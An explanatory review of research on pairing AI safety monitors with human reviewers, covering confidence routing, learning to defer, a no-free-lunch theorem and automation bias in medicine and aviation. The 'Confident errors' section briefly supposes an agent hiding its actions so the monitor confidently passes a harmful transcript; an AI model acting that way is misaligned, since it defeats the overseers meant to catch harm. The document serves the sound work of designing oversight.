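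A simpler method produced similar gains with language models. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, showed 171 neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered results, and asked them to pick the real one. Three Llama 2 models did the same task and were somewhat more accurate than the neuroscientists. The researchers combined the answers with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, giving more weight to more confident answers. Adding one person improved all seven possible combinations of one, two or three models. But the researchers had chosen test cases and models that kept the accuracy gap small, because they expected a person to add little to a far more accurate model.

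The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports the same pattern. Across more than 2,100 written patient cases, groups that mixed people and AI systems diagnosed more accurately than groups of only people or only AI systems. In all these studies a formula combined the answers, so the person didn't decide when to overrule the AI.

### Overruling a more accurate AI

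When a person has the final say on a verdict, there is no direct equivalent of giving their judgment a small weight. Suppose a team flags transcripts with a combined risk score above 50 and gives the reviewer's score a weight of one-eighth. A reviewer's score of 80 would change the outcome if the monitor's score were 46, because the combined score would be about 50.3. If the monitor's score were 20, the combined score would be only 27.5. So the reviewer can change the outcome only when the monitor's score is close to the threshold. A person with the final say can overturn any verdict, including the ones the monitor is most likely to have right.

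Campagner and colleagues proved that, when the AI is more accurate than the person and the team never changes an answer on which the two agree, the team beats the AI, and therefore also the person, if and only if justified overrides outnumber mistaken refusals. In both, the team keeps the person's answer when the two disagree. It is a justified override if only the person was right (an opportunity case) and a mistaken refusal if only the AI was right (an override-risk case).

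They checked this against seven medical studies in which doctors answered, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In the knee-scan study, 12 radiologists looked for lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. Of the 1,548 final decisions, 202 were justified overrides and 238 were mistaken refusals, which left the team 36 cases behind the AI. The radiologists lost another 10 cases by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed. Overall, the AI was right on 1,242 cases (80%) and the team on 1,196 (77%).

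| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | Justified overrides | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
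| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Only the last three teams beat both members, and in each of them the doctors were already slightly more accurate than the AI. These successes therefore show a less accurate AI improving more accurate doctors, not the reverse. For colorectal lesions, 21 specialists used a real AI tool on 504 video clips. Because the doctors were more accurate than the AI, it was important that they change their minds at the right times. They switched correctly to the AI's answer 827 times and incorrectly 540 times, a net gain of 287 cases. Changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed added another 72, so the team finished 359 cases ahead of the doctors alone, out of about 10,600. The X-ray study had the largest improvement, but it used only 12 images.

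Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts don't fit that explanation well. In those studies, the doctors kept about 85–91% of their correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed, so they didn't give in very often. They also kept 59–84% of their wrong answers when the AI rightly disagreed. The colorectal specialists kept only 64% of their correct answers, but just 23% of their wrong ones.

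Arithmetic explains much of the trap. Let p be the share of opportunity cases on which the person prevails and q the share of override-risk cases on which they do. With opportunity Ω and override risk R, the team beats the AI only if

p/q > R/Ω.

The more accurate the AI is relative to the person, the larger R/Ω becomes, so the person has to be more selective to break even. The radiologists prevailed on 91% of opportunity cases and 84% of override-risk cases, a ratio of 1.08, but they needed 1.27. The doctors who read heart traces were more selective, with a ratio of 1.45, but they needed 2.1 because the AI's advantage over them was larger.

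To show that a more accurate AI makes doctors less likely to correct its errors, researchers would have to vary the AI's accuracy while keeping the task and the doctors the same. These seven studies differ in all three. All four failures also used simulated AI, whose errors may have been harder to recognise than a real system's, although the colitis team succeeded with simulated AI.

### Combining forecasts when the AI's quality is unknown

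In the cases so far, a developer could measure how accurate each judge is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a decision-maker who can't. This decision-maker starts with a human forecast and wants to know whether adding the AI's forecast will improve it. This is a question about augmentation, the reverse of this section's main question.

A scientist, for example, might ask a language model to predict the results of many possible experiments. The scientist can easily compare the model's predictions with their own, but must run the experiments to find out which are right. The scientist therefore knows how accurate their own predictions are and how closely the model's predictions follow them, but not how closely the model's predictions follow the actual results. They want a rule that reduces their average squared error under every possibility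 they consider plausible.

The AI's forecast can correct the scientist's only if it tends to be higher when the scientist's is too low. Any ability to track the truth helps, because the truth includes what the scientist missed. Shared errors hurt, because the AI's forecast then tends to be too low when the scientist's is. If their errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, the errors don't cancel the AI's useful information, and giving its forecast a small enough weight is guaranteed to improve the scientist's.

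When the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee needs more. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Let γ be the highest plausible covariance between the two forecasters' errors, and let N be the share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is noise and not a response to the truth. A positive weight on the AI is certain to help if and only if

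γ < δN.

The guaranteed reduction in average squared error is then (δN − γ)² divided by the variance of the AI's forecasts. Suppose the person's average squared error is 0.5, half the variance in their forecasts is noise, δ is 0.4 and the AI's forecasts have a variance of 1. If the errors are unrelated, the person can be sure of reducing their error to 0.46. With γ at 0.1 they can only be sure of reducing it to 0.49, and at 0.2 no reduction is guaranteed. The AI's forecasts may still contain information that the person's lack, and the person could benefit from it if they knew the AI's quality.

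Both judges are noisy signals in this model, so a developer can swap their roles if they know the monitor's record well but have few verified results for a new reviewer. N then describes the monitor, and is small if the monitor is very accurate. If N is 0.1 and δ is still 0.4, γ has to be below 0.04 instead of 0.2. An accurate monitor therefore makes it harder to justify relying on an untested reviewer, even a useful one.

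Byun and Wilder then measured how strongly GPT-5's errors correlated with people's in two sets of human forecasts. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They tried several prompts designed to make the errors differ, such as telling the model to reason against the obvious view. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation, of −0.34 on the survey experiments. In that case, adding the AI's forecast reduced the squared error of recalibrated human forecasts by about 6%.

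The 0.96 probably overstates how much people and GPT-5 think alike. Two people who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will always be wrong by the same amount, because the toss itself is unpredictable. The human forecasts also had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice what answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score (0.25), which suggests a problem with the data or the scoring.

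### What experiments have found on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a preregistered meta-analysis, is the largest test of these ideas before generative AI became common. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations.

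On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger.

Augmentation was common even in the experiments where the AI was stronger. This is unsurprising because people can beat their own unaided performance by always accepting a better AI's advice, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) explains.

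Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied. They illustrate this idea with an earlier study that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

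The bird result supports the explanation. People who chose at random between their own answer and the AI's would have scored between 73% and 81%, so they must have been able to tell good advice from bad. The hotel result is less informative. People who kept their own answer in a random 22% of disagreements would also have scored 69%, without any ability to judge the advice. The result shows a loss in accuracy, but it doesn't show that being worse at the task made people worse at judging the AI.

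Participants may also have had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers as they went along. Results tended to be better with this feedback (g of 0.12) than without it (−0.17), although the evidence for a difference was weak. The evidence was stronger where the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain these results. Reviewers of AI agents may face the same problem, since they learn whether they were right only if somebody investigates the case afterwards.

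The average also hides enormous variation between experiments, much of which Vaccaro and colleagues couldn't explain. According to the preprint of their paper, about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, so they are fairly relevant to judging whether something is harmful, but few of the experiments resembled reading an agent's transcript. A person almost always had the final say, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about teams that combine independent judgements by formula, where less accurate people did help.

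The collection also ends in mid-2023, so it mostly covers older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on AI oversight, points out that the average loss was no longer detectable in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But newer evidence doesn't suggest the loss has gone away. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI. AI agents find the papers for it and extract the results. Across 171 results that included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than its better member, with a g of −0.35. Removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to a g of −0.20.

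Teams that divided a task between the person and the AI tended to do better, though the analysis can't show that the division was the cause. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work and excluded studies that weren't peer reviewed. Their breakdown by whether the person or the AI was stronger covers only augmentation. It is therefore still unclear whether weaker people hold back generative AI as much as they held back earlier systems.

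## Deciding which cases go to a person

Routing settles in advance who decides each case, so a reviewer can't overrule the AI where it is most likely to be right. In the simplest kind, the AI monitor decides the cases it is confident about and the reviewer decides the rest.

### Routing by confidence

The developer first needs a confidence score for each verdict. They can ask the monitor how likely its verdict is to be right, or run it several times and count how often it gives the same verdict. Results conflict on which works better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues tested both on 100 trivia questions and found that stated confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that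 agreement between runs was more than twice as informative as stated confidence by a standard measure. Stated confidence also depends on how the developer words the request. When Meyer and colleagues reworded it without changing its meaning, the stated confidence for 4–9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Small models' stated confidence may not be useful at all. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that they give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

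Next, the developer calibrates the score using cases with known answers. They group the monitor's verdicts by score and replace each score with the share of correct verdicts in its group. If the monitor is right on only 80% of the verdicts it scores at 95%, a score of 95% becomes 80%. Even leading models need this step. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 of them, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting that they were guessing.

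The developer then chooses a confidence threshold using cases held out from calibration. If the monitor and the reviewer have both judged these cases, the developer can compare their accuracy at each confidence level and set the threshold at the level below which the reviewer is more accurate. Alternatively, the developer can limit the error rate on the cases the monitor decides alone. This requires many cases, because even if 100 held-out cases above the threshold contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. For this reason, *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tests its system against an upper confidence bound on the error rate. New cases that score below the threshold go to a person.

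### Why a calibrated score can be useless

Calibration means the scores match how often the monitor is right. Routing also needs discrimination, which means wrong verdicts tend to get lower scores than right ones.

Suppose two monitors each judge 100 transcripts and get 80 right. Monitor A gives every verdict a confidence of 80%. Monitor B gives 50 verdicts a confidence of 98% and gets 49 of them right, and gives the other 50 a confidence of 62% and gets 31 right. Both are perfectly calibrated. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time on any group of transcripts then decides 50 of the cases in place of the monitor. With monitor B, the reviewer gets the 50 low-confidence cases, and the team gets 49 + 35 = 84 right. Monitor A's scores are all the same, so the developer has to pick the 50 cases at random, and the team gets 40 + 35 = 75 right on average, fewer than the 80 the monitor gets right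 alone.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for monitor A, which is no better than chance, and 0.78 for monitor B. A score can also discriminate well without being calibrated. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged. Recalibration can correct scores that are consistently too high, but it can't make them distinguish right answers from wrong ones if they didn't already.

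Published AUROCs vary widely. Meyer and colleagues measured about 0.95 for stated confidence and 0.78 for agreement across samples. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), the most accurate of four baseline methods had an AUROC of only 0.58, so its confidence was almost useless for identifying its wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71, in line with the published average. To reduce errors to 5% of the answers it gives, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If reviewers checked every withheld answer, they would check about 62 of every 100 cases.

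AUROC also averages over every threshold, while a monitor uses only one. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) warns that a high AUROC does not guarantee reliable selection when the permitted error rate is very low. A developer should therefore measure errors at the threshold they plan to use.

Even when a monitor has good discrimination, sending its hard cases to a reviewer can lower the team's accuracy if the reviewer struggles with the same cases. Suppose monitor B's reviewer is right on 80% of the cases the monitor finds easy but only 60% of those it finds hard. The reviewer's overall accuracy is still 70%, but the team now gets only 79 cases right (49 easy ones by the monitor and 30 hard ones by the reviewer), which is worse than the monitor alone.

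### The "no free lunch" theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this problem remains even when the judges are perfectly calibrated. In their setting, two or more judges each give a calibrated probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A judge working alone answers yes if the probability is above 50% and no if it is below. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns all the judges' probabilities into one answer, such as averaging them, following the most confident judge or routing by confidence.

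A strategy is "reliable" if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate judge. It is "non-collaborative" if it always gives the same judge's answer, except possibly when some judge gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If the chosen judge gives a probability of exactly 50%, the strategy must always break the tie the same way. The theorem is that every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative.

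The following invented example, adapted from their proof, shows how two calibrated judges can make a team that is worse than either alone. In each row, the first judge is the monitor in half of the cases and the reviewer in the other half.

| Cases | Truth | First judge's probability of harm | Second judge's probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Harmless | 90% | 40% |
| 54 | Harmful | 90% | 100% |
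| 4 | Harmful | 100% | 40% |

The monitor and the reviewer each assign a 90% probability of harm to 30 cases, of which 27 are harmful, and 40% to 5 cases, of which 2 are harmful, so both are calibrated. Working alone, each makes 3 errors at 90% and 2 at 40%, or 5 in total. If the monitor sends its 40% cases to the reviewer because those are its least certain, the reviewer corrects the monitor's 2 errors but makes 3 new ones. The monitor's 3 errors at 90% remain, so the team makes 6 errors. Averaging the two probabilities or following the more confident judge also gives 6.

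A judge's 90% is accurate over all the cases where that judge gives 90%, but not over those where the other judge gives 40%, which are all harmless. A developer who had checked past disagreements would know this, and could get all 64 cases right by answering "harmless" whenever one judge gives 90% and the other 40%. But that rule would fail in a setting where the same disagreements usually meant harm, and the probabilities alone don't show which setting the team is in.

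The exception for probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 leaves one safe way to collaborate. A calibrated judge who is completely certain is always right, so a team can let one judge decide every case except those where the other is certain. The second judge then corrects only obvious errors. The method isn't safe if the second judge overrides the first when only 95% sure. In practice, people who say they are certain often aren't calibrated. In the fact-checking experiment described below, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

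The theorem rules out a guarantee, but Peng and colleagues explain that teams can still do better if their members' judgements are independent or if someone has learned how those judgements relate to each other and to the truth. The theorem also applies only to accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If performance is measured by squared error instead, averaging the judges' probabilities never does worse than the worst judge.

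### Learning when to defer

Methods that learn from the joint record of a person and a model grew out of rejection learning, which dates from 1970. In rejection learning, a model declines to answer when its confidence is too low, and every refusal has the same fixed cost. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that the real cost depends on how well the person will handle the case. A model might be poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but if the doctor is even worse, the model should still decide. They called their alternative "learning to defer". It minimises

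L = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss],

where the sum runs over all cases, and s is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 otherwise. Rejection learning is the special case in which the person's loss is constant.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the most accurate rule is to defer when

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x),

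where x is everything the model can see about the case. Monitor B is right on 62% of its uncertain cases, so it should pass them to a reviewer who is right on 70% of such cases, but not to one who is right on 60%.

To learn this rule, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. The training loss for each example is

−log p(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer).

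The first term rewards the model for giving the correct answer a high probability. The second rewards it for deferring on examples that the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the best rule. Training needs only examples of the person's decisions and the right answers, so the method can be used even when the person knows things that the model doesn't.

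A developer could instead train the model first and then compare its confidence with an estimate of the person's accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste a limited model's capacity on cases the person already handles well. In *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar trained the model and its routing rule together to maximise the team's performance. Their main measure was a loss that combined the team's errors with a penalty for consulting people. On a galaxy classification task, joint training reduced this loss by an average of 39% for a very simple network, but only 9% for a larger one.

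They also tested it on 127 slides of lymph-node tissue that pathologists had checked for cancer. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell within a group containing just 10% of the slides. Joint training reduced the model's error rate in that group from 29% to zero, but increased it where the pathologists were almost perfect. The overall benefit was small, and with the largest network it almost disappeared unless missing a cancer counted as worse than a false alarm. This suggests that retraining a highly capable monitor to suit its reviewers might achieve little.

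Research from 2025 and 2026 deals more with the practical limits of these methods. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) uses a two-stage approach that keeps the model fixed and trains only the deferral rule, which suits developers who can't retrain their monitor. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develops training losses for choosing among several experts. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adapts the rule to a new expert from a few examples of their decisions, so developers don't need to collect a long record for every reviewer.

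A reviewer's accuracy also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) bases the deferral rule partly on whether a person's recent answers were right, so the rule can send them fewer cases when they tire. This works only if the developer finds out soon enough which answers were right.

### A fact-checking experiment

These methods generally treat the person's accuracy on a case as fixed. But it may change if the person sees the AI's assessment or knows that the AI has already handled the easy cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version August 2026) offers a way to account for this.

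A calibrated AI assessment x is the probability that a statement is true, and V(x) is the probability that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x when it answers "true" and 1 − x when it answers "false". It picks the more likely answer, so its accuracy is the larger of the two. The best policy gives a case to the person when V(x) is higher than the AI's accuracy, and otherwise lets the AI decide.

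The shape of V also shows what to tell the person. If the AI reports only its average assessment for a group of cases, people's accuracy is V at that average. When V is convex (curves upwards), this can't be higher than their average accuracy when they see each exact assessment, so hiding the exact assessments has no benefit. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see and not on how the policy produced it.

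To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 US adults online, who each checked 30 statements from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o provided the AI assessments without web access and was right on 73.3% of statements. V was approximately convex. When the AI's assessment was 57%, participants were right about 64% of the time. When it was 81%, they were right about 79% of the time and would have done better by following it. The best policy was to let the AI decide when its assessment was below 33% or above 69%, and to show people the assessment in the remaining cases.

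In a second experiment, 2,000 new participants each checked 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The table also includes results for the AI working alone, for comparison.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| People, with a simplified three-level assessment | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its assessment | 74.7% |
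| AI when confident, otherwise people with its assessment | 74.9% |

Predictions from the first experiment were within 1.6 percentage points of all five results. People alone were 4.4 points less accurate than the AI, but sending them the cases the AI was unsure about made the team 1.6 points more accurate than the AI. Also showing them the AI's assessments of those cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The assessments helped little because the AI was close to undecided on those cases. Even a statistical model that combined people's probability estimates with the AI's assessments was only 75.3% accurate.

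When people decided every case, their main mistake was overconfidence in their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's underuse of the AI's assessment would have raised it by only 0.1.

These results may not apply to trained reviewers reading long transcripts. Participants averaged 47 seconds per statement. Their unaided assessments correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.13–0.20), which probably made routing more effective.

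Agarwal and colleagues also used V to predict the effect of a better AI without running a new experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search agreed with the database on 86.4% of 5,000 statements. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of cases but would improve accuracy by only about 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o on the same statements. If people saw Sol's assessment and decided every case themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Errors in the database make Sol look less accurate than it is. When the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label.

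### Asking a person about one factor

A team can also divide a case into parts and ask the reviewer about only some of them. For the invoice agent, the monitor could assess the whole transcript while someone in the accounts department checks only whether the supplier really changed its bank details.

In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) develop a method for choosing these questions and apply it to peer review. They divided the assessment of a scientific paper into ten factors, such as originality and strength of evidence. A language model scored every factor, and the method chose a few to supplement with human judgements. A statistical model then combined all the scores to predict the average overall score that human reviewers had given the paper.

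In the linear version of the method, a human judgement is more useful if it is hard to predict from the AI's scores and the unpredictable part is more informative about the final result. Disagreement alone is a poor guide, because people and the AI may disagree about something that hardly matters. In the tests, choosing the factors with the most expected disagreement worked less well than the main method.

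The data covered about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. When GPT-5-mini predicted the overall score directly, it was off by an average of 1.9 points. A statistical model trained on its factor scores reduced the error to about 0.7, and adding one well-chosen human judgement brought it below 0.55. With the two GPT models, two or three human judgements predicted the score about as well as all ten, while it took four or five with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Choosing the same factors for every paper worked better than choosing them paper by paper, probably because there was too little data to learn the more complex rule.

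However, Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from finished reviews, whose writers had presumably read the whole paper. No reviewer answered a question about just one factor. The study also predicted those same reviewers' overall scores, not an independent measure of the paper's quality. It shows that a few judgements contain most of the information needed to predict a reviewer's score, but not how much time reviewers would save, since someone asked only about originality might still have to read most of the paper.

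### Confident errors

Under confidence routing, cases that the monitor gets wrong with high confidence never reach a person, so better reviewers can't fix those errors. Suppose a monitor misses 10 of 100 harmful transcripts and is highly confident about 4 of those misses. Even a perfect reviewer can correct only the other 6. Sending more cases to people helps only if the monitor is less confident in its high-confidence errors than in most of its correct verdicts.

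Running the monitor several times may not expose these errors either. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all the samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Routing by agreement would not have sent those answers to a person. An agent that hides its actions well could cause the same problem by making the monitor confident that a harmful transcript is harmless.

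The predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol show how large the problem can be. Sol is wrong on 13.6 of every 100 statements, according to the database's labels. People would see 13.9 of the 100, and Sol would be wrong on at most half of those, because a calibrated AI that picks the likelier answer is right at least half the time. At least 6.6 of the 13.6 errors would therefore never reach a person, though some of these would be mistakes in the labels, not Sol's.

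Learning to defer can catch some confident errors if they resemble past cases where the monitor was wrong and a person was right. But if the developer verifies only the cases that go to people, confident errors never enter the training data. The team will then look more accurate than it is, unless someone also audits a random sample of the cases the monitor decided alone.

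## How seeing the AI's answer changes a reviewer's judgement

Once a case reaches a human reviewer, the developer has to decide whether to show them the AI monitor's verdict. Reviewers who see the verdict often become more accurate, but their errors also become more like the monitor's, which weakens the main reason for adding human reviewers.

### Gaining accuracy and losing independence

Suppose a monitor judges 90 of 100 transcripts correctly. A reviewer working alone gets 60 of those 90 right, and 5 of the 10 that the monitor gets wrong. The two therefore disagree on 35 transcripts, and the monitor is right on 30 of them. Now suppose the reviewer sees the monitor's verdict before answering and adopts it in 80% of these disagreements, whether or not the monitor is right.

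| | Right on the monitor's 90 correct cases | Right on its 10 errors | Total right | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 60 | 5 | 65 | 95 |
| Reviewer who sees the verdict | 84 | 1 | 85 | 91 |

The reviewer's accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, but the opportunity falls from 5 cases to 1. If the reviewer deferred even more, their accuracy would keep rising until it reached 90%, when they would agree with the monitor on every case and contribute nothing. A developer who measured only the assisted reviewer's accuracy would see the improvement and miss the lost opportunity.

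### Automation bias in simulated flights

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots and students used automated aids in simulated cockpits. *Automation Bias* (1998), which they wrote with colleagues, defines automation bias as using automated cues in place of careful checking. This bias can lead people to follow a wrong prompt despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

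*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half had an aid that told them when to respond to the map or gauges. Over 100 events, the aid failed to prompt them six times and gave a wrong prompt six times. The researchers had told these students that the aid was fallible but the gauges and map were always right.

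Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts (65%). But the aid raised their average number of correct responses overall.

| | 88 events on which the aid was right | 12 events on which it failed | All 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
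| Students without the aid | 71.9 | 11.8 | 83.7 |
| Students with the aid | 83.0 | 5.6 | 88.7 |

This is the same pattern as in the hypothetical transcripts. The aid was right on 88 events, so the students who used it did about as well as the aid would have done alone, and they lost more than half of their ability to correct it. The scoring may exaggerate how well students did on the unprompted events, because it counted any response to one, even a wrong response, as noticing the event.

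Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system gave a false message of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots later said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one.

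### Wrong advice from medical AI

Medical studies have found large effects even among specialists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

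| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still misjudged most of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. Not all of the drop can be attributed to the AI's suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the study didn't test radiologists without the AI, so it can't show how many of those mammograms they would have misjudged anyway.

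*Automation bias in action*, a newer experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, made that comparison. It tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the British NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, as they judged mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, which appeared in July 2026. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. With the AI, they also looked at images of these cancers slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods.

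The effect on a team could be large. If an AI misses 10% of cancers and a reader independently catches 71% of those, the team misses about 2.9% of cancers. If the reader catches only 39%, the team misses about 6.1%.

False alarms from the AI didn't have the same effect. When it marked something that was harmless, readers correctly cleared the case 39% of the time, compared with 21% without the AI. A mark gives the reader something specific to examine and reject, but when the AI marks nothing, the reader has to decide where to look. This suggests that an AI monitor may damage a reviewer's judgement more by mistakenly calling something harmless than by mistakenly calling it harmful. The study was small, though, with only 14 cancers that the AI missed, and every reader did the unaided round first.

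Language models can also mislead people trained to use them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), physicians diagnosed six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI and that about 70% consulted the model. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. According to Patel, a physician who writes the newsletter *AI-Rx*, the errors affected three of the six cases. The group that received the flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group.

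If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the scores on the affected ones were about 23 points lower. But the comparison is with physicians who had good advice, not physicians working alone, so some of the difference may come from losing useful help rather than from being misled.

### When harmful cases are rare

Reviewers of AI systems also face a problem unrelated to the monitor's advice, which is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched simulated baggage images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

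Some of this follows from trying to be accurate. Suppose a reviewer scores each transcript by how suspicious it seems, and harmful transcripts score two standard deviations higher on average than harmless ones. If half the transcripts are harmful, the most accurate policy is to flag everything above the midpoint between the two averages, which misses 16% of the harmful ones. If only 1% are harmful, it is to flag only the most extreme cases, which misses 90% of the harmful ones. The midpoint becomes the best threshold again if one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. Rewarding reviewers for overall accuracy therefore gives them a reason to let most rare harms through.

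Harm is even rarer among the transcripts that the monitor passes. If 1% of all transcripts are harmful and the monitor misses a tenth of those, only about one in a thousand of the transcripts it passes is harmful. A reviewer who checks them has good reason to expect no harm, and this expectation may add to the effect of automation bias.

Removing easy cases does little to solve the problem. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, one of the baggage study's researchers, points out that about 0.4% of women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. Even if an AI removed half of all cases without removing any cancers, the share with cancer among the rest would rise only to 0.8%.

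### Underweighting the AI and counting evidence twice

Other experiments have found that people give an AI's advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probability for each condition, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use. They scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

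The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions but became no more accurate on average, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. Access to clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

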